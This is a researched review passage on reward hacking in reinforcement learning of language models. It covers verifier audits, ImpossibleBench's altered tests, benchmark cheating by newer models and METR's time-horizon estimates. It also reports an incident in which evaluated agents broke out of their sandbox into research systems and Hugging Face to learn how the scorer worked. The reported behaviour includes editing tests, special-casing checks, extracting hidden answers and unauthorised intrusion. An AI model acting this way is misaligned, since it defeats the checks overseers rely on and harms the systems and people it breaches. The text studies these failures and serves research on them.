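The results of all these audits depend on which responses the auditor includes. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) proposes generating wrong responses designed to pass, so that developers can find a verifier's faults before training. The method borrows from fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray starts with simple tasks whose answers are known and alters correct responses in specified ways. An arithmetic response might mention the right number but give a different final answer, and a program might print the expected output without computing it. Two verifiers then judge each response, one with deliberate faults and one with stricter rules. If the first accepts a response and the second rejects it, the developer has a probable fault to inspect.

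The faulty verifiers accepted 83.2% of wrong arithmetic responses, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none. Ray then added the strict rules one at a time to see which mattered.

| Task | False-positive rate as each check is added |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.3% at first; 23.3% after requiring a marked final answer; 23.3% after rejecting contradictory answers; 0% after tightening the numerical tolerance |
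| Tool calls | 87.4% at first; 74.8% after checking the tool's name; 37.4% after checking argument values; 24.8% after rejecting extra fields; 12.4% after rejecting duplicate fields; 0% after requiring an exact format |
| Programs | 55% at first; 26% after ignoring printed output; 0% after adding hidden tests |

The contradiction check removed no responses in this sequence, perhaps because the required marker had already excluded those the check would have caught. The order of the checks therefore affects how useful each one appears.

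When Ray drew responses at random from a fixed pool, two queries were enough to find an accepted error in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on tool calls. Ray also trained a very simple policy that chooses among response templates. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, the policy's average reward reached 0.97, while the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its responses.

In the same test, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on whether the developer requires that marking. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the responses, while Math-Verify could parse 90%. A third tool, which checks the format of tool calls, also accepted no wrong responses, but only because it failed to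 parse any of them. A false-positive rate of zero is therefore uninformative unless the auditor also reports how many responses the verifier could parse.

Ray designed the faults, the wrong responses and the strict rules together, so the strict verifiers' perfect score shows only that they handle the faults Ray thought of. The tasks are very simple, and Ray did not train a language model. The method is most useful for finding specific bugs, and its percentages are weak evidence of how often a real policy would trigger those bugs.

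### Why audits may understate the errors in training

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, so it depends on which wrong answers the policy writes, and training changes those. Suppose one in 1,000 wrong answers consists of stray symbols, and a judge accepts all of these but rejects every other wrong answer. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, and an audit of 200 wrong answers has an 82% chance of finding no errors. If training reinforces the symbol answers until they make up half of the wrong answers, the same judge's false-positive rate rises to 50%.

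Huang and colleagues observed such a shift. On their fixed sample of DeepScaleR responses, Math-Verify combined with the fine-tuned judge from the table had a precision of 0.98. After about 450 steps of training with this combination, the reward rose well above what GPT-4o's labels justified, because the policy had learned to write single symbols or meaningless text. They designed their test with contentless answers only after seeing this, and based it on the patterns the policy had found. But a judge's results on that test did not show whether a policy would exploit the judge. The same judge without fine-tuning accepted stray symbols almost as often, yet the policy trained with it never exploited this weakness.

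Evidence from other kinds of verifier is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that had no reference answers. Its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged became stronger, though this comparison did not involve training. During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the response had not met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge, and the accepted errors Zhang tracked on MBPP did not become more common either.

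False negatives can become less common during training, because a policy can learn the format that a checker accepts, as Egashira and colleagues' models did. Xu and colleagues measured false negatives during training on problems chosen for their difficulty, and found that the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of responses on average. Early in training, the checker accepted no response for 50% of prompts, while a language model labeled no response correct for 35%. This gap later narrowed. They also report that the share of prompts with at least one false negative rose to about half by the end, but this share is cumulative and cannot fall, so its rise does not show that the checker was becoming less accurate.

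Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's responses at the start and end of training. Each measurement needs fresh labels from outside the training loop, because Moya and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from the verifier's own record which accepted responses are wrong.

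## Reports on models trained at scale

Evidence about the largest models is rarely as well controlled as the experiments with faulty verifiers, which changed one thing at a time and compared the trained models. Developers seldom publish their verifiers or intermediate checkpoints, and nobody outside a company can train a second copy of its model with a different reward. An evaluator who catches a released model cheating cannot easily tell how much of the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, earlier training text or the wording of the test. Helff and colleagues faced this problem when they attributed shortcuts on logic puzzles to RLVR by comparing released models.

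### DeepSeek's reasons for using rules

DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it used rules to score reasoning tasks instead of learned reward models, whether those models scored individual steps or whole answers. It had seen reward hacking in large-scale training with learned reward models, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

DeepSeek still needed learned rewards for general requests, which have no answer to match. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety on 106,000 labelled responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, so the second stage of reinforcement learning used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

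DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which makes the effect of the reward unusually easy to see. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the only feedback was a rule-based reward for accuracy and format. This is strong evidence that training on the reward caused the improvement. It doesn't show that the rules worked better than a learned reward would have, because that comparison requires a matched run with a learned reward.

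R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought. DeepSeek traces this to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages. The reward did not discourage the mixing, though it probably did not cause it. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### Tests that contradict the task

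Rule-based rewards remove the weaknesses of a learned reward model, but a policy that can edit files and run programs has other ways to get a wrong answer accepted. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often released models use them. It took programming tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and used a language model to alter the unit tests so that no correct program could pass.

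In one task, the model has to write a function that counts certain integers in a range. For one input the right count is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. Replacing a single expected value like this is called a *one-off* change. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. The prompt tells the model to follow the specification, to stop and explain if the tests are wrong, and not to modify them, so any pass counts as cheating.

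GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short and involve a single file. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests at least 79% of the time, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised the test, gave different outputs on repeated calls, or made every comparison succeed.

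Changes to the instructions had large effects. These figures are cheating rates on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
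| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well for that model because it cheated mostly by editing them. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero for all models but also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks.

These comparisons keep the model the same and change only the instructions, so they show that the prompt affects cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on LiveCodeBench, for example, fell by 91 points without any change in its training. A model trained to pass unit tests might well learn to pass them by any means, but the comparisons can't show what effect the reward had, because a cheating rate depends on the instructions as well as the model and so doesn't measure how strongly past rewards favoured cheating.

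The SWE-bench figures are also less exact than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models whose training rewarded misbehaviour, excluded 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file itself, in some cases so that it no longer compiled. Zhong and colleagues had kept an alteration only if the tests failed both with the original solution and with no solution, but a file that doesn't compile fails in both cases and so passes this check. An agent that edits such a file may be repairing an obvious fault.

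### Newer models on a solvable benchmark

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports figures for newer models on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are meant to be solvable. The study looks for passes that a model did not earn, and classes some as violations and others as neutral. The table covers models that had one attempt at each task, and its last column subtracts both classes from the passes.

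| Model | Tasks | Passed | Violations | Neutral | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Fable 5.1 scores lower than Fable 5 on the tests, and Astra scores lower than Sol. Excluding unearned passes puts Fable 5.1 well ahead of Fable 5 and Astra well ahead of Sol. A developer who used these tests as a reward would have reinforced Fable 5's behaviour on 52 tasks, and on 39 of them the pass was a violation.

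The shares do not estimate how often these models cheat across the whole benchmark. Two models passed all 104 tasks in their sample, which suggests that the sample was not random. Violations were also specific to the benchmark. Fable 5 had none in 352 passes on another one, MCP Atlas. The sharp falls from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and from Sol to Astra suggest that developers can change this behaviour quickly, but the figures don't show whether different rewards, better verifiers or something else caused them.

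### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in June that its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. The measurement is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as expected. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

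| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success means treating wrong answers as correct if they were accepted. If cheating is counted as failure, the estimate may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both assumptions but leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the estimates robust, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge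 that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Each treatment also requires someone to recognise cheating. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to rebuild whole programs, gave models internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine language-model judges voted on each task, and a majority flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed with each other on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks.

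Part of the difficulty is defining cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, argues that an evaluation's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood about the rules. This is a sensible standard for interpreting scores, but it deliberately leaves open whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, so a high cheating rate is weak evidence about the model's goals.

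METR tested finished versions of Sol and did not compare versions trained on different rewards, so its results do not show what caused the cheating. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But it warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. Astra's zero violations on SWE-Bench Pro could therefore reflect either a real improvement or violations that it learned to hide.

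### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a known software vulnerability and asks it to retrieve a piece of data, the flag, to prove that it exploited the vulnerability. Many of the agents worked on tasks that may have no solution.

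Both OpenAI and outside investigators concluded that the scorer had a central role. The agents found a way to get their flags without solving the tasks. They inferred from public descriptions of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer did not check this. Many agents that already had their flag kept going to satisfy the nonexistent check, which did not improve their scores.

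Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score by an unintended route.

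The attack happened during an evaluation, so investigating it can't establish whether earlier rewards had taught the models to act this way. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents from training or check OpenAI's claims about them. The evidence on training comes from OpenAI's technical report, which describes a review of past training runs, including the models' chains of thought.

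In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set the time of a social media post, but its interface didn't allow this. It gained control of the machine, changed the time and also received a positive reward. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing of infrastructure became more common over training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

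This is better evidence about the reward than any of the benchmark results, because OpenAI could observe the behaviour, its reward and its later increase in the same training run. An exploit that scored above the rest of its batch would have become more likely. But a model may also find more exploits simply because it becomes more capable during training. A second run with the loopholes closed would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not describe one. It says only that reinforcement of such behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

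Other conditions also mattered. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part. In a test after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and software it uses for customers. As with ImpossibleBench, the same trained model behaved very differently in another setting.

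The unsolvable tasks resemble the questions in the abstention experiments. If reporting a broken task earns no more than failing it, any exploit with some chance of passing is worth trying. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the abstention results also apply here, this reward will need to be set carefully, since too large a reward could teach a model to give up on hard tasks it could solve.

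The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning.

### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the way reinforcement learning works does not imply that a model wants reward, even if a model that exploits a scorer looks as if it does. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the reward scales an update that strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation need not represent the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues mention a well-known example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand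 end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His example is a system trained to eat pizza that would give up the pizza to get the reward. He predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce such systems.

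Turner later used his website, TurnTrout, to answer readers who thought that reward hacking in language models had proved him wrong. He says researchers use the term for two different things. *Specification gaming* means finding an unintended solution that earns reward, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program. *Reward optimization* means trying to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. Turner's claim was only about reward optimization, and he describes what researchers have observed as almost entirely specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually trained a model towards tampering with its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

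Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments, that training could not reinforce a desire for reward because a system early in training knows nothing about it. A language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about how to satisfy a grader and this increases its reward, training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. Restricting the argument to policy-gradient methods doesn't rule out reward optimization, because a simple update rule can train a network that itself plans ahead.

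The opposing view is that capable models do come to pursue reward, or something close to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that models show early signs of such motivations, and that reward is only one of several similar goals a model might acquire. For example, a model might try to pass every check it meets without caring about the number the training program records, though this would usually produce the same behaviour as pursuing reward.

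Evidence from a model's written reasoning is hard to interpret. OpenAI research published in March 2026 found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased as capabilities-focused training went on. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical reply, quotes the researchers' caveats that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period and that it may be impossible to say whether a model reasons about grading for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner similarly notes that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its training text.

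Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment that doesn't rely on what the model writes. When a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that optimises for the grader's approval acts exactly like one that tries to do the task. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tune a model on artificial documents that make it believe the grader's rewards conflict with what users or developers want. They then measure how often the model follows the grader and how often it follows the users or developers.

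Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how beliefs about the grader affect a model's behaviour by changing those beliefs in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. Apollo reports that the checkpoints often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. Because the researchers changed the beliefs directly, the experiment can show that the beliefs affect what the model does. The evidence linking this behaviour to reinforcement learning is weaker, since it comes from a trend in one run. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model gets.

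This result is evidence against a strong version of Turner's position, that training on reward teaches only habits that happened to earn it. It does not yet meet the standard he set for his prediction to fail, which requires a system to choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time in varied situations, to do so because of ordinary reinforcement learning, and to try to influence the reward signal itself. A model can follow a grader's preference without tampering with anything, perhaps because it treats that preference as evidence of the right answer.

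Most of the cheating on coding benchmarks is specification gaming in Turner's sense, which both views predict. The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with his view. Agents there tried to deceive the scorer and looked for ways to alter their own records, which comes close to his third condition, though OpenAI found little sign that they were also trying to fool human reviewers. But many of their tasks were impossible, so these agents never had to choose between an honest solution and a passing score. Other agents read the message board, reasoned that the attack was wrong and declined to join, which would be surprising if the training had given every agent an overriding desire for reward.
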